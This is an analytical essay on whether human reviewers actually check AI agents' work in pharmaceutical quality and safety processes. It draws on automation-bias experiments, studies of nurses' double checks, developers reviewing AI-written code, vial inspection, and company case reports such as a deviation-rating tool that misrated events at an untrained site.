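For the earlier reviewer, whose $5 of effort raises the chance of being right by 0.7 percentage points, the reward and penalty together must come to more than $714. A lost career could easily cost the reviewer $500,000, but only if someone discovers the error and blames the reviewer:

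| Chance that a missed error costs the reviewer their career | Expected penalty per missed error | Expected loss avoided by one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $3.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 | $0.35 |

Fear alone justifies $5 of effort only in the first row. The liability argument therefore depends heavily on how often anyone traces a bad batch back to a careless approval, and inspectors have trouble proving that a review was inadequate.

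No penalty will help if the reviewer cannot find the error, for example because they have no access to the weighing records. Time is also limited, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that even motivated supervisors can verify only so much. If a reviewer has eight hours and 40 reports that each need half an hour, 24 of them will not get a proper review, however much the reviewer fears the penalty. The reviewer can refuse to sign those 24, but a manager waiting for the batches may not accept that.

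A signatory who fears punishment for approving bad work, but not for rejecting good work, may send back anything doubtful without investigating it. The signatory then catches more bad reports but also rejects more good ones, so an approval may be little better evidence than before that a report is sound.

### Experiments on accountability

The best-known experiments on accountability and automation used a simulated flight. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. A computer aid announced most of the events that needed a response. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

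*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students did on this task when nobody held them accountable. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. On average, they underestimated its accuracy, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

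Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then used this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They held some students accountable for one aspect of their performance and others for none. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding students accountable for their response time or for how well they tracked the target did not reduce these errors.

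A quality reviewer usually has to answer for both accuracy and speed. FDA may not ask about an approval's accuracy until years later, if ever, but a manager may ask about overdue records every week. If the students' results also apply to quality reviewers, a firm that measures reviewers mainly by turnaround time could lose much of the benefit of making them legally responsible.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a flight simulation and found, in *Automation Bias* (1998), that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterward, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also know that their mistakes can kill people,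 so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may add little. The same may be true of a pathologist or a Qualified Person.

Later experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors only when they were not held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterward, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The study did not measure whether people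 caught the partner's errors.

Wilkins notes that in earlier studies the researcher was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effects last. Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. Signatories know beforehand that they are accountable, but they often know their audience too. If that audience is a plant manager who wants the tablets shipped, approval is the easiest decision to justify.

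### Higher stakes with AI advice

Experiments with AI advice have mostly varied money instead of accountability. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people looked for fake reviews with an AI's help, and researchers put them under pressure by making them feel they could lose a potential payment. The added pressure led them to reject the AI's wrong advice more often. Explanations from the AI did not change this effect.

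How the money is paid matters as well. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's advice and paid them in one of three ways:

| Payment | Correct answer | Bonus for solving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on any image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance. With the flat bonus, some people pursued the extra payment even when that meant getting images wrong. A firm that rewarded reviewers for disagreeing with an AI agent might likewise see more reports sent back but no more errors caught.

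The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers indirect evidence that people check AI output more carefully when they have a stake in the outcome. The four studies it covers that found no automation bias all used specialists on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that lack of incentive was a large cause of the bias. Expertise could explain the difference equally well, although specialists can show the bias too, as Dratsch's radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions on a task they knew.

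*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to end in December 2027, is testing the question more directly by varying whether people are accountable for an AI's errors when they forecast demand for a product. None of these experiments put anyone's license or liberty at risk, and for ethical reasons none could. Real legal responsibility can also fail, as it did in the Theranos case.

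### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which someone is held responsible for something they could have done little about. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Early press coverage blamed human error, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that set off the accident, and other people had designed the control room.

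Elish finds a similar problem in the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. A drug firm could create the same problem by validating an AI agent on the assumption that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, because any mistake that got through would then count as the reviewer's.

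In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The technicians had no way of knowing, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. People are easier to blame when they seem to have had a chance to intervene. A signature under the word "reviewed" gives that impression, even if the signer never saw the records needed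 to find the error.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, warning that users may become "liability sponges" without the authority or resources to supervise the agents. It says effective oversight requires people to know what the system can do, see its actions, control its behavior, and intervene in time. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that in medical research and clinical pathology, only people who are able to check can bear responsibility.

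### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Reviewers must also oversee an algorithm that the agency usually adopted on the grounds that it predicts better than they do.

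The second argument is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

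Green would let an agency adopt an algorithm with human oversight only after the agency had justified using the algorithm at all, shown evidence that the planned oversight works, and won public approval. Green would let the algorithm make most of the decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Software that releases a normal potassium result fits that description well.

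### Which premises hold for a quality unit

Elish and Green were mostly writing about operators, police and judges. A quality unit differs from them in several ways:

| Premise | Does it hold for a quality unit? |
|---|---|
| The person has little control over the outcome | Mostly no, because the firm cannot lawfully release a batch without the unit's approval |
| The person has to step in suddenly | No, because the batch waits in quarantine |
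| The person cannot see what went wrong | Often, if the reviewer has only the agent's report |
| People cannot reliably catch the system's errors | Partly, depending on the records and time they have |
| Leaders escape the blame | Less than elsewhere, because FDA holds the firm responsible and the Park doctrine reaches executives |
| Vendors escape the blame | Largely, because GMP duties fall on the drug maker |
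| Review makes a flawed system look acceptable | Yes, if the firm uses it in place of validation |

Signers may have less power in practice than on paper. A junior reviewer whose manager overrules every rejection is in much the same position as Elish's operator, even though the quality unit as a whole has the authority to stop the batch. A Qualified Person is better placed to refuse, but is also easy to blame, because their name is on the certificate and they must rely on checks by many other people.

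Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is weaker for drug records than for courts, because a quality reviewer can open the equipment log and see whether the scale failed at 10:40, as the agent's report states, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. The evidence against human reviewers comes largely from predictions and quick judgments, where no such record exists. Still, the log helps only if the reviewer opens it, and specialists in the experiments with wrong AI advice often missed errors that were in plain view.

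On validation, the American rules partly answer Green's objection. Under section 211.68, a firm must still check its software even when a person signs, and in 2008 FDA refused to let validation replace a human check. The European draft is more open to the objection because clause 3.3 allows for less testing of a model when a person makes the final decision. But unlike many of the policies Green criticizes, the draft calls for the firm to monitor that person.

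Purolea's owner was legally responsible all along, but that could not make anyone do a check that nobody there knew was necessary. A Qualified Person or head of quality who knows a check is needed can put the threat of liability to good use by refusing to approve an AI agent's work until the firm has tested both the agent and the people reviewing it.

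## Field studies of people who check and approve routine work

Nurses can also lose their licenses over a serious mistake with a medicine, and many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain doses before a patient receives them. This is much like verifying the weighed ingredients of a tablet batch, and researchers have watched nurses do these checks for months at a time.

### Double checks on children's wards

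A children's hospital in Sydney required nurses to double-check most medicines. Its policy set out the steps for an independent check, in which the second nurse had to verify the drug, the calculation and the prepared dose before hearing the first nurse's answers. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observers' notes with each child's chart to find errors.

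| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Double check in which one nurse gave the other information | 3,296 (93%) | 409 (26%) |
| No double check, or an incomplete one | 231 (6%) | 1,161 (74%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

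Only 1% of doses got the check that the policy described, although counting second signatures would probably have given a compliance rate of about 94%. For nearly all the other doses, one nurse primed the other, for example by naming the drug. An AI agent's report primes a quality reviewer in a similar way, because the reviewer reads the agent's explanation for the high tablet yield before looking at any weighing record.

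Where the hospital required a double check, errors were as common in doses that got one as in doses that did not. The error rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, and one dose could involve several. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Double checks may therefore have a modest benefit, which the study could easily have missed with only 231 doses for comparison.

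Where double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do one. They may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt, which would give the second nurse something to look for. But these nurses were also less likely to be multitasking. The researchers adjusted for that, but other differences may remain.

The required checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

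### Studies in other hospitals

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and four colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals and rated three as good. One of the three, from Finland, linked double checks to 56% lower odds of an error. Another, a simulation, found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across all the studies, adherence ranged from 52% to 97%. None measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

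Nurses also skip some parts of a check more than others. At one British children's hospital in the review, they double-checked at least 90% of the time on 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time on the dose calculation. That step probably takes the most thought, and a slip there can cause a large overdose. A record marked only "checked" would not show which steps had been double-checked.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. The error rate was 3.0 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.1 with two. However, the trial relied on staff to report some kinds of error. The Sydney observers found roughly 700 errors per 1,000 doses where double checks were mandatory. The two studies covered different medicines and defined errors differently, but a gap this wide suggests that staff reports miss most errors. A laboratory that judges its software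 by the lack of complaints would miss errors in the same way.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. The institute agreed that good studies were scarce but still recommended that hospitals use independent double checks judiciously. This is reasonable, because studies of checks that were hardly ever independent can't show that independent ones fail.

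In a simulation trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent double check.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
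| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Together, the two nurses caught 78% of the errors. They would have caught about 89% if both had worked as well as they did alone and had missed errors independently of each other. The second check therefore found about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, instead of two-thirds. Part of the reason was social loafing, or making less effort when someone else shares the task. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, and for them the double check brought no significant improvement. If a firm adds a second signature to an AI agent's reports, the first signatory could similarly read them less carefully.

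A check can also cover the right step and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were present when the nurses began their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. The nurses had checked the step containing the error in 14 cases and had not checked it in the other 15. Better adherence might have helped only in those 15 cases. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

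Nurses often have practical reasons for skipping checks. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and the belief that a particular dose carries little risk. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits increased adherence in some of the studies they reviewed. But researchers often count a check as done when someone has documented it, so a program could raise adherence without making anyone check more carefully.

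### Developers who review code from AI agents

Software developers now review a great deal of work by AI agents, and many do so in public. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent submits a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, and a developer can approve it, ask for changes or comment. These reviewers work under no pharmaceutical or laboratory rules, and the law does not generally require a qualified person to sign for the code. Their records are useful because they cover repeated reviews of AI work by the same people.

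In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The developers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Inline comments, which developers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

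The 14.5-point figure is the difference between the two ends of the series. When Yu and colleagues split each developer's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. That is a better estimate of how much a typical reviewer changed, although half of the developers had written 17 reviews or fewer. About 52% of all the developers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Even at the end of the series, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals.

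Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less closely after many uneventful reviews. The obvious alternative is that the agents' code got better. They ran several checks to separate the two:

| Check | Result | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proposed changes | Stayed about the same | Changes of the same size had fewer faults |
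| Experience compared with calendar date | Approval rose with experience | Reviewers learned to give agents better instructions |
| Human-written code in the same projects | Approval fell | Only the agents' code improved |
| Developers who reviewed several agents | Similar rises for three of the four agents | Those agents all improved |
| Inline comments | Fell most where approval rose most | Reviewers found less to criticize |

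Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so developers had not become more lenient about all code. Better AI code would produce the same pattern. The figures are also monthly averages for groups whose members could change, because only 26 developers had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both periods for a comparison within each person.

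The comments don't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents for good reason would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But a comment usually records a problem that someone found, so a developer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write. The time between a pull request and its review is also a poor measure of attention. Its median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

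Approval rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose 750 of 1,000 proposed changes have a fault, and reviewers approve 10% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones, for a total of 300. If the agent improves so that only 660 are faulty, equally careful reviewers approve 372. If the agent doesn't improve but the reviewers start to approve 20% of the faulty changes, they approve 375. The approval rate rises from 30% to about 37% in both cases, but the share of approved changes that are faulty falls from 25% to 18% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second.

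Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They gave good evidence against a general rise in leniency, but they did not separate habituation from better code. To do so, they would have needed to know whether a growing share of the approved changes later turned out to be faulty.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, which leaves about 16% with any human review. Within projects that had both AI and human authors, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, which suggests that they were not neglecting AI work in particular. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written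 code.

According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is evidence that reviewers don't simply rubber-stamp AI-generated code, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more correction.

People also seem to treat small, frequent approvals differently from larger ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test the company commissioned, people refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automatic check, so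 it had an interest in the result. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users give it more autonomy.

### Inspectors of injectable drugs

Some of the best measurements in drug manufacturing come from studies of people who look for particles in vials and syringes. Every container of a sterile injectable drug has to pass a visual inspection. *The reliability of operators when visually inspecting parenteral drugs* (Sadeghipour and Bugmann, 2007) reports on 11 staff at a Geneva hospital pharmacy who examined sets of 100 vials, ten of which contained particles. It also gives results for five expert inspectors at a drug company, who each examined a set of 250 syringes ten times. Eighty of the syringes were defective.

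| | Hospital staff | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of defective containers found | 65% | 62% |
| Lowest and highest individual result | 30% and 100% | 56% and 66% |
| Good containers wrongly rejected | 7% | About 10% |

The hospital required its inspectors to find at least 80% of the defective vials on two separate tests. Four of the 11 inspectors succeeded on both, two on one and five on neither, although all had passed an eye examination and a training test. Three of the four who succeeded on both were the pharmacy's most experienced inspectors, but the fourth had never done the job. Sadeghipour and Bugmann also cite earlier research in which two inspectors rejected nearly the same number of vials from a batch but not exactly the same vials, so a steady rejection rate is weak evidence that inspectors are rejecting the right ones.

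These were tests, so they do not show how the inspectors behaved during routine work. Defects were also far more common than in normal production, which probably made them easier to find. Even so, a trained person who knows about the test and has time to look can miss a third of the defects.

Particle size explains some of the misses, so an inspector's catch rate means little without a description of the defects. A Pfizer manager quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* put the chance of seeing a particle at just above zero at 50 microns, 40% at 100 microns and more than 95% at 200. The particles in the Geneva vials measured 100 to 500 microns, so some were close to the limit of what people can see. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, three technicians found all the visible particles in a small set of vials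 by eye, while an automated system found 28%. The glass particles in that set measured at least 224 microns.

To qualify, inspectors of injectable drugs must show on a test that they can find known defects, and they typically requalify at least once a year, according to *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* (van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The paper's survey of five Dutch hospital pharmacies found that these tests varied considerably.

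Manufacturers often also check the day's actual work. After inspectors have inspected a whole batch, someone examines a sample of the containers they accepted and compares the number of defects with a preset limit, as *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* explains. This can reveal errors among approved items, which the study of AI code could not do.

Checking a sample can still miss many defects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vials contain particles and the inspectors perform like the company experts. They will accept about 8,900 vials, 38 of them contaminated. A random sample of 300 accepted vials would contain one or two contaminated ones on average, and a second inspector no better than the first would find none almost half the time.

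## What companies report about AI agents in signed work

Drug makers test the people who inspect vials, but they have published almost no such tests of the people who approve AI drafts. Most public information about this work comes from the companies doing it, their software vendors and their consultants. They usually report what the AI does and how much time it saves, but seldom how many of its mistakes reviewers catch.

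### Drafts, searches and summaries

Companies make their boldest claims about clinical study reports, which describe a drug trial's methods and results and can run to 300 pages. Merck (2025) announced that a platform using language models had cut the average time to produce a first draft, including full human review, from 180 hours to 80. It also reported half as many errors, but that figure combines errors in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography, so it doesn't show whether the drafts had fewer wrong results or mainly fewer typing mistakes. McKinsey published the same numbers, but it helped build the platform.

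Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports a larger cut in writing time, from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Anthropic sells the model. A Novo Nordisk director quoted on the same page says writing time fell by 90%, which would leave about a week. Drug Discovery and Development, which quotes an executive at the vendor Yseop, puts typical savings on study reports at about 30%.

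Resaro, an outside company, has tested a tool that drafts study reports at MSD, as Merck is known outside the United States and Canada. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) explains that the report's author selects the trial protocol and tables of results, receives a 14-section draft and edits it. The testers had no direct access to these sources, so they reconstructed them from the generated report. Another language model compared the text with the reconstructed sources, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. If the same wrong number appeared in a table and in the text, this test would have counted the text as correct. The test covered one report, and the published account gives no error rate.

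In manufacturing, Fujifilm Biotechnologies uses generative AI to help staff write up deviations, search about 20 years of records and find possible causes. Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) notes that the company's digital chief gave no error rate or measured time saving. The article also warns that such a tool could rank similar-looking events above one with a more relevant cause. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* (August 2026), Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, describes AI that flags unusual batch record entries for a reviewer. His article explains how companies should introduce such tools and does not report results.

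EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), a more neutral source, lists uses that companies discussed with European regulators, including drafting regulatory submissions and processing reports of side effects. AI can extract, code and translate the details of a side-effect report and write the narrative. EMA doesn't count the companies or separate the tools they were using from those they were exploring. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* found that much of the research on using these models for drug safety was still at the proof-of-concept stage. It also found that models were more consistent at extracting information than at judging whether a drug had caused a reaction.

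Most of these tools write, search or flag something and then wait for a person to act. Few of the published examples are agents that carry out a whole investigation.

### How many companies use AI

Survey results differ widely, partly because the surveys covered different people and different work. *Quality Management Industry Report* (Sharkov, 2026) presents a survey by ZenQMS, which sells quality management software. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson) reports a poll of a webinar audience. *AI in Pharmacovigilance* is by Ivigee, a drug safety services firm. *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* (Indian Pharma Post) reports a survey by the analytics firm GlobalData. *The Growing Case For AI To Support Pharmacovigilance* is by Sun, Li and Patel (2026), who work for the drug services company Cencora.

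| Source | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkov, February 2026 | 100 life science quality teams | 10%, in quality work |
| Anderson, August 2026 | Webinar audience, number not given | 16%, in GMP documents, with formal governance and human review; another 28% piloting |
| Ivigee, 2026 | Drug safety staff, number not given | 56% applying it or experimenting; another 6% "fully" reshaped by it |
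| Indian Pharma Post, mid-2026 | 157 pharmaceutical professionals | 34%, for particular functions; another 25% piloting |
| Sun and colleagues, January 2026 | Organizations, number not given | 7%, to summarize safety cases |

The first two are closest to the work of a quality unit and suggest that official use was still uncommon in these units in 2026. Even if ZenQMS had chosen its 100 teams at random, the true share could be from about 6% to 17%.

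Unofficial use may be much higher. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*, which summarizes a paper by the software vendor Qualio, asserts that staff are "probably" already drafting deviation reports with AI without a policy or a record. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, Brice Dreamer, a consultant at Eliquent Life Sciences, told O'Connell that almost every hand goes up when he asks an audience who has used AI at work, but nobody admits to submitting the output unchecked when he asks about that. Few people would admit it in front of colleagues, and an anonymous survey would still miss reviewers who wrongly believe they checked.

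### One safety letter, step by step

Bayer's French subsidiary has published an unusually detailed account of one task. When a physician or patient reports a side effect, the company often has to write back for more details, such as when the symptoms began. Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, describe how staff do this with a language model:

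1. A safety officer enters the report in the company's database.
2. An evaluator on the global safety team lists questions that would complete the case.
3. The officer chooses the relevant questions and adds any that are missing.
4. The officer gives the model the details of the case to fit into an approved letter template.
5. The model drafts the letter and translates the evaluator's English questions into French.
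6. The officer reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it.

The officer therefore makes decisions before and after the model does its part. At the last step, the officer can compare the draft with the original report and the chosen questions. The published workflow has no separate signature, so the officer approves the letter by sending it.

Three officers handled 48 cases without the model and then 74 with it in early 2024. The average time per case fell from 22 minutes to 17, a reduction of 23% after adjusting for the officer, the recipient and the number of questions. Benaïche and colleagues did not study the model's reliability because they considered it only a drafting aid. They did check replies to the letters, and found that 36% of recipients replied when the model was used and 42% when it was not. That difference could easily be due to chance.

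The reply rate is a weak check on the letters' accuracy. If the model changed "before" to "after" in "Did the rash start before the second dose?", the patient might reply just as promptly, and the wrong answer would go into the safety record. The study also doesn't show how much of the five minutes saved came from less typing and how much from less careful reading.

### A model trained at the wrong kind of site

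The most informative published failure appeared in Pharmaceutical Online on November 4, 2026. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, had advised a European drug company that built an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. Staff described the incident and answered a few questions from the tool, which then proposed a risk rating and text for the corrective action. Someone on the quality team had to approve each rating.

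During a periodic review, Bhandari and the company compared the ratings by site and found that one site had only medium and low ratings. The company had trained the model on deviations from a sterile manufacturing site but not on data from this one, which did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile", which the packaging staff had little reason to write, so it gave low or medium ratings even to events that should have been rated high.

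For example, a packaging operator might report finding labels for 500 mg tablets on bottles of 250 mg tablets. That could be dangerous, but the description does not involve sterility. The reviewer would see a medium rating and a sensible plan to clear the line and retrain the operator, and might well approve both.

The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. Bhandari does not name the company or say how many deviations were misrated or whether any of them affected patients. He also sells advice on such problems. But companies rarely have to publish such internal failures, so accounts from consultants may be the only ones available.

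### Why the ratings looked right one at a time

Suppose 10% of the packaging site's deviations really are high risk. A sound tool would rate the other 90% medium or low, so a single medium rating tells the reviewer almost nothing about whether the tool works. The evidence is in the absence of high ratings, which becomes noticeable only over many events. If *q* is the share of deviations that are high risk, the chance that a sound tool gives no high ratings in *n* events is:

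chance of no high ratings = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Ratings compared | Chance that a sound tool gives no high ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

After 60 events, the company would have strong evidence of a fault. But if three reviewers handled 20 events each, any given reviewer would have a 12% chance of seeing no high ratings even if the tool were sound, and so would have only a little reason for suspicion.

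A reviewer could still have caught individual mistakes by rating each event before looking at the tool's answer. That would have kept the mislabeled bottles from going through as medium risk. But the reviewer would probably have treated the mistake as isolated, because that one record doesn't show that the tool rates every event at the site below high risk.

Combining the sites would also have hidden the problem. Suppose the sterile site had 300 deviations and the tool correctly rated 60 of them high. The packaging site had 60 deviations, and the tool rated none of them high when it should have rated 6 high. Across both sites, the share of high ratings would be 16.7% instead of the correct 18.3%, a difference unlikely to worry anyone. The company found the fault because it separated the results by site. The pattern was only a reason to investigate, since a site with only minor deviations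 would produce the same ratings.

### Agents in toxicologic pathology

Toxicologic pathologists examine animal tissue to find out whether a possible drug causes harm. In June 2025, Histofy, which develops AI for this work, held a closed discussion with pathologists and others at a professional meeting in Chicago. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) presents the conclusions. Six of the paper's 17 authors work for Histofy, and most of the others work for drug companies or contract laboratories.

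The paper proposes a team of agents that would cover most of the reporting process. One agent would collect the study data, another would analyze them, a third would search earlier studies and the literature, and a fourth would write the report. A fifth would check the report for gaps and inconsistencies. The paper gives no results from a working system.

The participants all agreed that the system should assist pathologists, who should keep "full editorial control" and be able to correct or reject its work at every stage. Several had seen AI tools invent plausible references. They wanted each statement in a draft to be traceable to its source, and recommended starting with studies outside GLP, such as early research. Completed studies would be especially suitable because they already have a pathologist's report for comparison.

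A pathologist with editorial control can change a draft but may not find what needs changing. The participants also described severe time pressure, since pathology comes near the end of a study and often has to make up for earlier delays. The checking agent might help catch inconsistencies, such as two different animal counts in the same report. But if the first agent had left an animal out of the data, the whole report could be consistent and still wrong.

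### Fewer corrections and faster reviews

Rajpoot and colleagues suggest judging a trial of such a system partly by how much of the AI's text pathologists accept without editing. Dreamer, however, told O'Connell that managers should investigate if the correction rate drops to zero or review time suddenly falls, because reviewers may have stopped checking.

Anthropic reports that Novo Nordisk's review cycles fell by half as reviewers became more satisfied with the AI's reports. It presents this as a success, but shorter review cycles are as ambiguous as the rising approval rates for AI-written code.

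The measures a company uses to judge training may also discourage checking. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Upskilling Is Now a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) Capability*, Arora recommends comparing an AI investigation draft with the batch documents, laboratory data and equipment logs, but also lists fewer review cycles as one sign that training has worked. Reviewers who check every draft this way will probably send more of them back, at least at first.

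Published correction rates are rare. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, two nurses reviewed 188 texts, some explaining pathology findings, that a small language model had drafted for bladder cancer patients. Only 7 needed no changes, 122 needed minor revision, 52 needed major revision and 7 were unusable without rewriting. The nurses initially put 48 of the texts in different categories, so a correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the draft. Drafts from larger, newer models would probably need fewer corrections.

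Chris Meier, an industry manager, told Clinical Trials Arena that AI drafts of clinical documents are about 80% to 90% good and that human oversight can "easily" bring them to 100%. The experiments with wrong AI advice give little support for "easily". Lush (2026) is more pessimistic in *QP In The Loop*, a talk to fellow Qualified Persons. He listed rubber-stamping by the human in the loop among the signs that a company is misusing AI, and warned his audience that they could become scapegoats. He also credited AI with a 60% reduction in human error in projects he had worked on. His slides include no data on how common rubber-stamping is and no explanation of how the reduction was measured.

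## Methods for testing whether a review is real

A drug maker can test whether its reviewers are approving records without checking them properly. It can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, or have a second person review some of the same records without knowing the outcome of the first review. Other methods are meant to make careless approval less likely or easier to notice. Most of the evidence comes from outside drug manufacturing, and some of the methods are only proposals.

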